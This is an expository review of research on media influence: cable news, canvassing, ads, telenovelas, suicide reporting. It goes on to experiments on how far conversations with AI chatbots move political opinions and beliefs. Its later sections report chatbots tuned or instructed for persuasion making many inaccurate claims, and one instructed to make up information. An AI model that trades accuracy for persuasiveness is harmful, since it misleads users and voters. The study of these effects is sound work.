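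The effect did not fade between 2000 and 2004, which is some evidence against the view that viewers fully correct for bias. A viewer who knows that a channel favours Republicans should discount its praise of them, and the channel's influence should then disappear. DellaVigna and Kaplan suggest that viewers may not discount enough. Selective reporting could also make the effect last, because even a viewer who discounts everything on the channel does not learn what it leaves out.

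Fox also raised the Republican vote in Senate races by 0.7 points, even though it gave most of those races little coverage. It seems to have changed people's general political leanings rather than their opinion of particular candidates.

Once nearly every cable system carried Fox, researchers needed another source of accidental variation, so they used channel numbers. People watch channels with low numbers more, and Fox's number in each place had little to do with local politics. *Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) found that viewers who watched 2.5 extra minutes a week because of the channel's position became 0.3 points more likely to vote Republican. *The Effect of Fox News Channel on U.S. Elections* (Ash, Galletta and colleagues, 2021) made a similar comparison over two decades. Lowering the channel number by one standard deviation made little difference to the Republican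 vote in 2000 or 2004, but raised it by about half a point in 2012 and about 0.6 points in both 2016 and 2020. It also raised the share of people who call themselves Republicans by about 0.75 points, though this result was only marginally statistically significant. The published version, *From viewers to voters* (2024), states the rightward shift in party identity more firmly.

The total effect of Fox News on votes is much less certain. According to the American Economic Association's *Pulling voters to the right* (2017), Martin and Yurukoglu estimated that Fox added 3.59 points to the Republican vote in 2004. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated 0.15 to 0.2 points nationwide for 2000. Fox's audience grew between those elections, but the larger estimate also comes from a model of how voters choose what to watch and how watching changes their views. The model extrapolates from the effect of a few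 more minutes of viewing to a country without Fox.

### Campaigns before an election

By contrast, Kalla and Broockman's best estimate in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017) is that campaign contact has zero effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election. They combined 40 existing field experiments with nine new studies. From the earlier experiments, they calculated that contact in the last two months persuades about 1 voter in 800, or 1 in 175 at the most optimistic.

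The researchers added new studies because the existing ones on personal contact were imprecise. They worked with Working America, which sends canvassers to talk to voters about jobs and the economy. In the randomised studies, the organisation first invited voters to take online surveys with dozens of questions on varied subjects, so that they would not connect the surveys with a later visit. A canvasser then came to the door and either made the case for a candidate or delivered a placebo message. In both groups, the researchers followed up only people who had opened the door, so everyone they compared had met a canvasser. In the old and new studies combined, personal contact within two months of an election moved votes by 0.58 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.50 to 1.66).

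The same organisation's canvassers did persuade voters in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, where they raised support for its candidate by about 11 points. All the candidates in a primary belong to the same party, so voters can't use the party label to choose between them. Campaigns on ballot measures, where people vote directly on a proposal with no party label, also moved votes, by about 3 points on average.

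Opposing campaigns did not cancel out a real effect either, because an opponent would have had to know which voters were in the treatment group and reply only to them.

Kalla and Broockman found two exceptions to their estimate of zero effect. One is that early contact can persuade people at first, but the effect wears off. In Ohio's 2016 Senate race, canvassing in late August and early September raised support for the Democrat by 0.12 standard deviations, or about 6 percentage points by their conversion, but the effect had disappeared by election day. Similar canvassing nearer the election had no effect even at first. In the experiment with a Texas governor's television advertisements, the effect also disappeared within a week.

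Campaigns also sometimes change votes when a candidate holds an unusually unpopular position and the other side works hard to find the voters who would object to it. In one experiment, a campaign surveyed voters individually and sent letters to those it judged persuadable, and the letters moved votes by 3.9 points. But most voters don't answer such surveys, which limits how many people a campaign can reach this way. Kalla and Broockman warn that with so many experiments, a few successes could be due to chance.

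The results on personal contact and on Fox don't conflict, because they measure different things. The experiments on personal contact mostly estimate the effect on people a canvasser spoke to, which is close to zero. The half-point shift from Fox is an average over whole towns where few people watched, so the effect on each viewer was far larger. Viewers can also watch a channel for an hour every evening for years, far longer than the few minutes a canvasser gets on the doorstep.

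### Political advertisements

Average effects near zero could hide large effects in opposite directions. An advertisement might win over Democrats but repel Republicans, or work in March but not in October. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested this in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* by repeating one experiment for 29 weeks of the 2016 presidential campaign. Each week they showed people one or two current campaign advertisements, or a car insurance commercial as a placebo, and then asked them about the candidates. Altogether they tested 49 advertisements on 34,000 people.

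The average advertisement moved a candidate's rating by 0.049 points in the intended direction on a scale from 1 to 5. That is about 1.2 points on a 0–100 scale, far less than the effect of conversations with chatbots. Voting intentions moved by 0.7 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. Effects varied little. Attack ads worked about as well as promotional ones, and Democrats, Republicans and independents shifted by similar amounts.

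The series also shows how single studies can mislead. Each weekly experiment had only 1,000 or 2,000 participants, so its result could be well above or below the true effect by chance. If journals had published only the few statistically significant weeks, readers would have seen several large effects in different directions, and theorists would have looked for the feature of each advertisement that caused its effect. Some older claims about what makes a message persuasive may have started that way.

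The experiments measured opinions immediately after people watched an advertisement on a survey screen, which should make the measured effect larger. But a real campaign shows its advertisements repeatedly, and these experiments showed people at most two.

### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

A later field experiment by Broockman and Kalla tested weeks of exposure instead of minutes. They used data from internet-connected televisions to find heavy Fox News viewers who hardly watched its rivals, and recruited 763 who were willing to try CNN, a channel most of them disliked. *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022) reports that these people watched about 14 hours of Fox a week on average. In September 2020, two months before the presidential election, the researchers paid a random 304 of them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead. The paid group watched 5.8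 hours of CNN a week. The researchers used quizzes on the programmes to check this, and report in Picot's *Priority Theme Spotlight* that viewers answered 12.4 of 15 questions correctly.

CNN had reported at length on the severity of the pandemic, while Fox had concentrated on racial protests. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* reports that the CNN group were afterwards 6 points more likely than the control group to believe that other countries had controlled the pandemic better than the United States. They were also 6 points less likely to believe that Joe Biden would end police funding and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail. Their rating of Donald Trump fell by 3 points. But they did not change party, their attitudes to policing, climate change and race hardly moved, and the researchers saw no effect on how they voted.

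These viewers learned from CNN without coming to like it any better. They also became more doubtful that Fox would report it if Trump did something bad. This fits poorly with the idea that partisans reject whatever comes from the other side. It also suggests that distrust is a limited defence, since the viewers accepted selected facts from a channel they distrusted. CNN was selective too. Broockman and Kalla note, for example, that it gave less coverage than Fox to Trump's success in getting Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain to normalise relations.

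Two months after the payments stopped, most participants had gone back to watching Fox. Lempinen reports that their former opinions had returned as well. Kalla is more cautious in the Yale account, calling the later data inconclusive and saying that many of the effects appear to have dissipated. Besides any forgetting, the participants were again watching hours of Fox every week, and Broockman and Kalla think this continual supply of one-sided coverage keeps partisan opinions in place.

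Repeated viewing would explain how the effect of a single message can fade within weeks while the effect of a channel lasts for many years. Fox can influence its viewers for years without changing them permanently if they keep watching.

### Soap operas and the number of children

Almost all these studies concern messages about politics or products. *Economic and Social Impacts of the Media* (DellaVigna and La Ferrara, 2015) reviews a different kind of influence, in which people watch for entertainment and change their lives as a by-product, with the clearest case in Brazil.

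Brazilian women had about six children each in 1960 and a little over two in 2000. During those decades, the television network Globo brought its nightly soap operas, or telenovelas, to one area of the country after another. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) examined 115 telenovelas. Of the main female characters aged 50 or under, 72% had no children and 21% had one. Small casts are easier to write for, and the writers were not promoting small families, but viewers still saw an appealing life with few children.

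The researchers used the spread of Globo's signal much as DellaVigna and Kaplan used the spread of Fox. They compared births in areas that Globo had reached with births in areas it reached later, adjusting for lasting differences between places and for the national trend. Where the signal was available, a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year was about half a percentage point lower, or roughly 5% below the average. The effect was strongest among poorer women and women in their middle and later childbearing years, so women seem mainly to have stopped having children earlier rather than started later.

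Globo's signal carried news and advertising as well as telenovelas, and it could have arrived along with roads, jobs or clinics. To separate the effect of the telenovelas from these other influences, the researchers looked at what parents named their children. In areas with the signal, there was a 33% chance that the 20 most popular names for newborns included that of a main character from that year's telenovelas, compared with 8.5% in areas without it. A new clinic can lower the birth rate, but it would not lead parents to choose those names. A rival network that relied on imported programmes had no comparable effect on births when it arrived, which also suggests that Globo's own stories mattered.

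The children's names show that viewers paid attention to the characters and copied something from them, but they don't prove that the same parents copied the small families. Globo also explains only a small part of the national decline, with a 5% reduction compared to a total fall of more than 60%.

Evidence from India is similar. Jensen and Oster (2009), in *The Power of TV*, surveyed women in rural villages from 2001 to 2003, while some of the villages were getting cable television. After cable arrived, women were less likely to say that a husband may beat his wife and less likely to prefer sons, and they reported more say in household decisions. Births also fell. The changes came within a year or so, and villages that were about to get cable had not already been changing in the same way. But the study has two problems. Villages did not get cable at random, and women who watched city life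 on television may have learned which answers sound modern without anything changing at home. The fall in births is less open to the second problem.

DellaVigna and La Ferrara mention research on American teenagers that linked the reality show *16 and Pregnant* to short-run changes in Google searches about fertility choices. Searches indicate interest, but not whether anyone made a different decision.

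### What people would otherwise have done

Time in front of a screen replaces something else, and DellaVigna and La Ferrara build a small model to show why this matters. Suppose people divide their time among several activities, and one of them, such as watching a soap opera, becomes more attractive. Then

change in outcome = s × (b − B)

for each unit of added attraction, where s is the share of time people spend on that activity, b is the activity's own effect on the outcome, and B is the average effect of all their activities, weighted by the time they spend on each. The sign depends on whether b is larger than B. An activity can be harmful and still improve matters if it replaces something worse.

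A violent film can reduce assaults overall, even if it causes some, by keeping people out of bars. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a violent film leads to 2 assaults for every 100,000 people who see it, while an evening in bars would have led to 5. Each 100,000 extra tickets then mean 3 fewer assaults. Researchers who compared weekends with and without popular violent films found less violent crime when the films were showing. This result covers only the short run. DellaVigna and La Ferrara know of no credible estimate of how watching violent films for years affects people, because violence has been on American screens for so long that there is no suitable comparison group.

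Displacement can also affect politics. DellaVigna and Gentzkow report that when television spread through the United States in the 1940s and 1950s, turnout in congressional elections fell by about 2 percentage points per decade. Many people had switched from local newspapers to television and knew less about local politics, so turnout could fall without anyone on television telling them to stay at home. Turnout fell much less in presidential elections, which television covered well.

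The model is simpler when the content changes unexpectedly and the audience stays the same. People who watch the evening news every day will watch it whatever it covers, so they don't give up another activity to see the new content, and a change in their behaviour afterwards reflects the content alone. DellaVigna and La Ferrara give news of a suicide as one example.

### Reports of suicide

Researchers have long suspected that some vulnerable people imitate suicides reported in the media. *Association Between Suicide Reporting in the Media and Suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler et al., 2020) combined studies that counted suicides before and after news coverage. Suicides rose by about 13% in the weeks after the media reported a celebrity's suicide. When the reports named the method, deaths by that method rose by about 30%. General reporting on suicide had no clear association with later suicides.

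All the evidence that news reports of a suicide lead to more suicides is observational, because nobody can run an experiment on this. A well-loved person's death might cause grief and despair however newspapers report it, and studies that found no effect may have gone unpublished. The best sign of imitation is that suicides by the reported method rise more than suicides by other methods, which grief alone would not explain. Most of the studies follow people for only about a month, which is too short to show how long the risk lasts.

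Changes in reporting provide a second kind of evidence. In 1987 Austrian newspapers adopted guidelines that discouraged dramatic coverage of suicides on the Vienna underground. *Preventing Suicide by Influencing Mass-Media Reporting* (Etzersdorfer and Sonneck, 1998) found that suicides and attempts there fell by more than 80% between the first and second halves of that year and stayed low. The study covered one city, with small numbers and no control group, but such a large and lasting fall is unlikely to be due to chance. Newspapers saved lives by leaving out details, without making a better case against suicide.

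### Why people resist a campaign and copy a serial

Part of the contrast between campaigns and soap operas comes from how researchers measure their effects. Globo lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by half a percentage point, which is about the size of Fox's effect on the Republican vote and too small to detect in a survey of 1,000 women. But the effect on births accumulates over 30 childbearing years to about 0.15 fewer children per woman, while a campaign has to produce its whole effect by election day.

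Prior commitment explains more of the difference. Most American voters have chosen a party long before a canvasser visits, and they use the party label to judge what he says. The same canvassers did well in a primary, where voters couldn't rely on the label. Knowledge also makes people harder to influence. People who followed politics closely changed their opinion of Ronald Reagan less than others did after the Iran–Contra affair, a scandal over secret arms sales, and people who had tried the yoghurt ignored its commercials. By contrast, a woman may be undecided for years about whether to have a fourth child, and she has no party label to guide her.

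Voters have also usually heard the main arguments for both candidates by the last weeks of a general election, so hearing another adds little. This fits the finding that contact works early in a campaign but not near the end. Opposing messages can't be the whole explanation, though, because Brazilians heard them too, from a Catholic Church that taught against contraception, and birth rates still fell.

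People spend longer watching a television channel or serial than reading a leaflet. Longer exposure is not enough by itself to change votes, since four weeks of watching CNN changed what Fox viewers believed but not how they voted. However, four weeks is short compared with the years people spend watching telenovelas.

Finally, a soap opera may change viewers' idea of what is normal without presenting an argument they could disagree with. Epistemic vigilance, the checking of sources and arguments described by Sperber and colleagues, needs a claim to check and a speaker with a motive. A character with one child and a nice flat makes no claim, and her writers want only an audience. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence does not isolate it. Telenovelas differed from campaigns in all these ways at once, and nobody has compared a serial with an equally long run of arguments for small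 families.

### What carries over to chatbots

A chatbot that argues for a candidate in late October faces the same party loyalties and opposing messages as a canvasser, so the results of past campaigns are a reasonable first guess at its effect. The chatbot has the clear advantage of being able to answer a voter's particular objections for as long as the voter wants to continue, but canvassers can do this too, and their average effect was still close to zero.

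An assistant that someone uses every day is more like a television channel than a canvasser, because it can influence them repeatedly. The Fox results suggest that if its answers leaned one way, the effect of any single answer could fade, but the next day's answers would renew it. A chatbot can also report selectively, as a channel can. Its users can ask what it has left out, but they would have to suspect an omission first. Outsiders would also find a chatbot's slant harder to spot, because its conversations are private and differ from one user to the next, whereas anyone can watch Fox and criticise its slant.

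The influence of soap operas transfers less easily to chatbots. A telenovela shows characters living with their choices night after night. Neighbours watch the same episodes, so they come to share an idea of what is normal. A chatbot that answers questions about recipes has neither effect. One that plays a character, such as a companion or friend, comes closer, but its user meets that character alone, without neighbours following the same story.

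Displacement applies fully to chatbots. Someone who asks a chatbot about an election might otherwise have read a newspaper, asked a relative or done nothing, and the chatbot's effect on their knowledge depends on which of these it replaced. Television's displacement of newspapers shows that such an effect can be important even when nobody is trying to persuade anyone.

Chatbots are also harder to study with the methods that worked for television. DellaVigna and La Ferrara point out that researchers can find accidental differences in access to a particular channel much more easily than differences in access to the internet as a whole. Fox News and Globo reached one area after another, so researchers could compare areas that had the channel with areas that didn't have it yet. ChatGPT became available to most people with an internet connection on the same day, so researchers have had to rely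 mainly on experiments in which they assign people to conversations.

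## How far a conversation with a language model moves opinions

In the most demanding of these experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested language models against people who argue professionally or competitively. Their paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, draws on 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, collected between October 2025 and May 2026. The lead author, Kobi Hackenburg, also led the 2025 Levers study, which found the average shift of 9.4 points.

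### From the first rating to the last

As in the Levers study, participants in the 2026 experiments rated a statement about British policy on a 0–100 scale before and after a written conversation. This time they were randomly assigned to talk with an AI system that argued for the statement, a human who did the same or, in the control group, a chatbot that discussed a neutral topic. Participants didn't learn whether their partner was a person or a machine. A typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes.

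Suppose someone starts at 40 and finishes at 56, while similar people in the control group go from 40 to 42. The effect is 14 points, which is the person's 16-point change minus the control group's 2-point change. These numbers are invented, but the AI systems moved people about 13 or 14 points further than the neutral chat did.

Of the participants who opposed a statement at first, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human persuader, depending on the kind.

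The researchers asked participants to rate the same statements for the last time in September 2026, five to ten months later. By then, most of the shift had disappeared.

### What makes a model more persuasive

The Levers study examined which features of a chatbot affect how far it moves opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models with 76,977 people on 707 political issues, and varied the model's size, post-training, instructions and the information it was given about the user.

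Larger models were slightly more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training adding about 1.6 points. Post-training could matter more, since two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were thought to be equal in size differed by 3.5 points.

The researchers' own post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, using a reward model to choose among a chatbot's drafts. This raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anyone can download such a model, so a persuader doesn't need access to the best commercial systems. The reward model added only 0.6 points to the effect of commercial models, perhaps because their drafts resembled one another and left less to choose from. Training models to imitate persuasive conversations made no detectable difference.

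The researchers also compared eight sets of instructions. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points. One told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, 27% more. Two methods that human campaigners use did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which starts by drawing out the listener's views at length.

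Personalisation added much less than many people had feared. The researchers gave some models the participant's first rating and written reasons, and in some versions also their age, gender, party and other details. This added 0.4 points on average to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than 1 point. As *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) explains, targeting can work only if people respond differently to the same message. The small gain suggests that, on policy questions, most people respond to similar arguments. But the comparison measures only the value of knowing things about users in advance, because a chatbot without this information can still adapt to what they write during the conversation.

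A combination of the most persuasive features moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they had disagreed at first.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. But in the later and far larger Levers study, conversation was clearly more persuasive than a written message from the same model, by as much as 52% for GPT-4.5.

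### More claims, more of them false

Most of the features that made models more persuasive also increased the number of checkable factual claims they made in a conversation, or their information density. Hackenburg and colleagues used one language model to extract 466,769 claims from the conversations and another, with web search, to rate each for accuracy from 0 to 100. On a sample of messages, the ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

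Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the versions tested, and 75% among commercial models.

About 81% of the claims were accurate, but the more persuasive versions tended to be less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. Users of the fact-heavy version therefore read around ten inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about two for the others. The reward model also lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. The most persuasive combination of features made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate.

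The false claims were probably a by-product of pushing models to produce many facts, and not what made them persuasive. A model may run out of facts it knows and start inventing plausible ones. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Across the whole study, versions with more false claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. However, the instruction to make up information raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points, so that test is weak evidence about how persuasive more extensive, deliberate lying could be.

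The loss of accuracy also isn't inevitable. Training on past persuasive conversations made models 4.9 points more accurate without making them less persuasive.

False claims gave no advantage, but this is only partly reassuring because they had no clear disadvantage either. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equally large changes of opinion. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants felt that the partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

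### Candidates in three countries

People may hold firmer views about candidates than about policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested this before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants rated their preference between the two main candidates from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot that argued for one of them, then rated their preference again. According to the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, the American conversations had three rounds of messages, and the chatbot was told to stay respectful and factual while fitting its arguments to the voter's preferences.

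| Country | Participants | Gap between people who met opposite chatbots | Gap when chatbots avoided facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 points | not tested |
| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 points | 4.2 points |
| Poland | 2,118 | 9.9 points | 2.2 points |

The ten-point results for Canada and Poland measure the gap between people who talked to chatbots on opposite sides. People in both countries moved only about 5 points in either direction from their own first ratings. The American gap was smaller, at 2.9 points, though Lin's co-author David Rand told Scientific American that the effect was substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements.

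American voters had seen both candidates for years, and people who know more are harder to influence. A further experiment in Massachusetts, on a ballot proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, fits this explanation. The proposal had no party label, and voters had probably thought about it less. Among 193 people without extreme views, those who talked to a chatbot arguing for it ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those who talked to one arguing against it. Human campaigners also do better on ballot proposals than in general elections.

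The American chatbots also increased people's stated likelihood of voting. After talking to a chatbot that supported their candidate, Trump supporters said they were 2.6 points more likely to vote, and Harris supporters 2.4 points. The increase was concentrated among people who weren't already certain to vote.

In Canada and Poland, researchers randomly assigned some chatbots to avoid facts and evidence, which gives stronger evidence about the role of facts than a correlation could. This restriction shrank the gap by more than half in Canada and more than three quarters in Poland. Removing personalisation in Poland made no statistically significant difference.

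Chatbots arguing for Trump made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for Harris. Lin and colleagues found the same difference when they had 12 other models write opening replies to the same voters. They used a language model to check the claims, but on average, nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans (801 people in total) agreed with its verdict on all 80 sample statements. A campaign could therefore spread false claims without asking the model for them, because the model has more accurate material for one side than for the other.

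### Against human persuaders

Until recently, AI systems were not clearly more persuasive than people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite a 2023 meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, which found AI no more persuasive than human communicators on average, and a 2021 debating system that could not match professional debaters. Later studies suggested that chatbots could equal or beat ordinary people recruited online, but these recruits have little training and often little reason to try hard.

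The 2026 experiments gave humans a much better chance against the AI. The researchers first held a three-week tournament in which 1,154 people competed to change strangers' minds, and invited roughly the top tenth to compete against the AI. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and spent about eight paid hours on research. The best persuader in each of these two groups won £1,000. A separate experiment used 19 professional canvassers, who had typically already held about 10,000 conversations.

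| Persuader | Shift compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

No individual human was more persuasive than the AI average. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with 13.9 for AI in the same experiments. AI was also more persuasive than humans on all ten issues.

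For the coaching, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, their messages were 19% longer and they made 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their effect on opinions rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

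Slowing the AI down and shortening its replies worked better. Its replies normally averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. People talked to the slow version for as many turns as to the fast one, so longer conversations don't explain the fast version's lead.

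### Why the machines win

The slowed AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned both fell by about 12 points. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much, and they found it more human. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come more from the amount of material it supplies than from charm or empathy.

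Human persuaders who made more claims were also generally more persuasive, and once Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues controlled for the number of claims, there was no clear difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, which reported on the Levers study, had left open why reciting facts makes chatbots more persuasive but not humans. The later experiments suggest that facts help humans too, but that people can't type enough of them to match chatbots.

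Additional claims seem to have diminishing returns. The fast AI made 25 extra claims and was 4.2 points more persuasive, or about 0.17 points per extra claim. The Levers study found 0.3 points per claim, in conversations that averaged only about six claims. If this pattern continues, even much faster or more knowledgeable models would gain little by adding more facts.

It isn't certain that the facts themselves persuade people, because slowing the AI changed the length, speed and content of its messages all at once. Making many claims might persuade because each claim adds something, because one of them happens to suit the reader, or because a long list looks like a strong case. A language model can produce a long list for any position, so the list's length is poor evidence that the position is true. A reader persuaded by length alone would be making the same mistake as the reader in the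 Bayesian example.

The experiments also put the human persuaders at a disadvantage they wouldn't always have. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out text written by AI, and the persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. A real campaign could give its staff prepared paragraphs to paste. The persuaders were also strangers to the participants, and a friend or a family doctor might be more persuasive than any of them.

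### Raising money

In a fourth experiment, the same team tested whether the advantage in changing opinions extends to raising money. They recruited 18 canvassers from a company that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked to a canvasser, an AI system or a neutral chatbot for about ten minutes and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The researchers instructed the AI to explain what an individual donation achieves, because earlier experiments on petition signing had suggested that conversations full of information change attitudes more than actions.

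Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. More people donated after talking to the AI, and donors gave larger amounts.

This is good evidence that a conversation can change what people do as well as what they tell a researcher, at least when the cost is small. It is weaker evidence about why. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven influences the researchers asked about, from emotional appeal to concrete plans for giving, but people who have just decided to donate may rate everything about the conversation more highly. The canvassers also had to work in writing, without the voice and face they would have on a doorstep. About four and a half months later, when participants received another £1, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much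 they gave.

### Against campaign advertisements

In 2025, Chen, Kalla, Le and three other researchers found no significant difference in persuasiveness between an earlier Claude model and campaign advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) repeated the comparison with seven newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In two American experiments with 19,145 people, the chatbots were more persuasive than the advertisements.

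An advertisement raised the share of people who supported reduced university fees for illegal immigrants by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. For opposition to a higher minimum wage, the increases were 5.9 and 13.6 points. The minimum-wage comparison is less reliable because a technical fault left the advertisement blank, and the researchers had to adapt a result from their earlier study. All these figures measure how many people take a side, so they aren't comparable with points on a 0–100 scale.

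The advertisements lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while a typical chatbot conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot. On immigration, the advertisement had two thirds of the chatbots' effect in much less time. A campaign that can hold a voter's attention for only a minute might reasonably keep using advertisements.

These experiments also complicate the explanation that chatbots persuade people by supplying facts. Chen and colleagues used the Levers study's instructions to give many facts, but found no overall increase in persuasion. The instructions seemed to help Claude and Grok, but GPT-5's effect fell from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points. Conversations in which chatbots cited more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Opinions shifted more in conversations where the chatbot urged the user to do something, such as contact a representative, though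 chatbots may have suggested action more often to users who already agreed.

Chen and colleagues also question the evidence from Canada and Poland, because forbidding a model to use facts may make it worse at arguing in general. But the two groups measured different things. Chen and colleagues had a language model rate how prominent sources and numbers were, while the Levers study counted all checkable claims, with or without a source. Overall, the evidence is fairly strong that a chatbot is less persuasive when it can say little of substance, but weak that telling a capable model to use more facts always helps.

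### How long the effect lasts

Most of these results come from questions people answered within minutes of the conversation, and the effects fade considerably over time. In the Levers study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

Estimates of how much of the effect lasted are less certain for the American election experiment. Lin and colleagues contacted participants again more than a month later and checked whether those who had shifted right after the conversation still held their new position. About a third of the effect on candidate preference remained. But this method can count changes that the chatbot did not cause. For example, someone who entered their first rating wrongly and corrected it in the second would appear to have made a lasting shift. In a direct comparison of people who had talked to chatbots on opposite sides, about a quarter of the effect remained, which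 was too small to distinguish from zero.

The longest follow-up covers the 2026 experiments on policy. Among the 2,782 people who answered again after five to ten months, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero, so the AI's lead over humans was only 1.5 points. A lasting shift of 1.9 points from one short conversation is still notable, since the effect of canvassing in Ohio's 2016 Senate race had disappeared by election day.

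### Politeness and paid attention

Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. Anyone who answers the same questions before and after hearing an argument can probably guess the purpose, and according to Nature Asia (2025), participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. A neutral control conversation does not remove this bias, because the control group hears no argument to agree with.

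Demand effects can't easily explain the differences between chatbots, however. The Polish chatbots that avoided facts had just as obvious a purpose as the others but less than a quarter of the effect. Politeness is also unlikely to last ten months, so the remaining 1.9 points probably reflect a real change of opinion. The 11 points that disappeared are harder to interpret, because the follow-up can't show whether people forgot the arguments, heard better ones since, or in some cases never changed their minds.

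Most participants stayed beyond the second turn, though they didn't have to, which suggests that they found the conversations interesting. But payment affects who listens, and they had all signed up to take surveys for money and had set aside time to do so.

Suppose a campaign offers its chatbot to 1,000 voters and 20 of them talk to it for 15 minutes. If each of the 20 moves by 13 points, the average across all 1,000 voters moves by about a quarter of a point. If the effect then fades as it did in the 2026 experiments, less than a twentieth of a point remains after several months. The share of 20 in 1,000 is invented, but the calculation shows why a chatbot can outperform every alternative it is compared with in a survey and still have little effect on an electorate.

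## Whether people can tell sound arguments from unsound ones

Most experiments on persuasion by chatbots concern policies or candidates. People can reasonably disagree about these, so a shift of opinion doesn't show whether the argument behind it was sound. Conspiracy theories are a better test of whether human reasoning can be exploited, because most of the popular ones are false. If chatbots can talk people out of these theories but not into them, truth helps to persuade. If they can do both equally well, people are responding to qualities that false arguments can also have.

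### Talking people out of a conspiracy theory

In 2024 the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that talking with a language model lowers belief in conspiracy theories. Each participant described a theory they believed and why they believed it. A model summarised the theory in one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). A chatbot then argued against it. Belief fell by 0.79 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.15 in another, and the change was still present two months later. Many psychologists had assumed that no brief conversation could do this, because they thought people hold such beliefs out of distrust or group loyalty rather than because of evidence.

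In *Just the Facts*, the same three researchers looked for the cause by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. In their first experiment, 1,290 Americans talked with GPT-4, starting with an average belief of 82 out of 100.

| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the standard conversation) | 10.9 points |
| They told participants the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
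| They presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 points |
| They told the AI to inform and not to persuade | 11.6 points |
| They told the AI to keep its replies short | 13.8 points |
| They told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 points |

Only the last change clearly weakened the effect. In that version, the chatbot still told people their theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and sympathy, such as asking them to think of the victims of the September 11 attacks. It made less than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

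Telling people the AI's aim did not detectably weaken the effect. But the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the standard effect, so the warning could have prevented a third of the change without the researchers noticing.

In a second experiment, with GPT-5.2 and 903 people, belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation, 11.8 after a single message written for the participant, and 1.4 after a chat about an unrelated subject. Arguments that address the particular belief can therefore produce most of the effect without a conversation.

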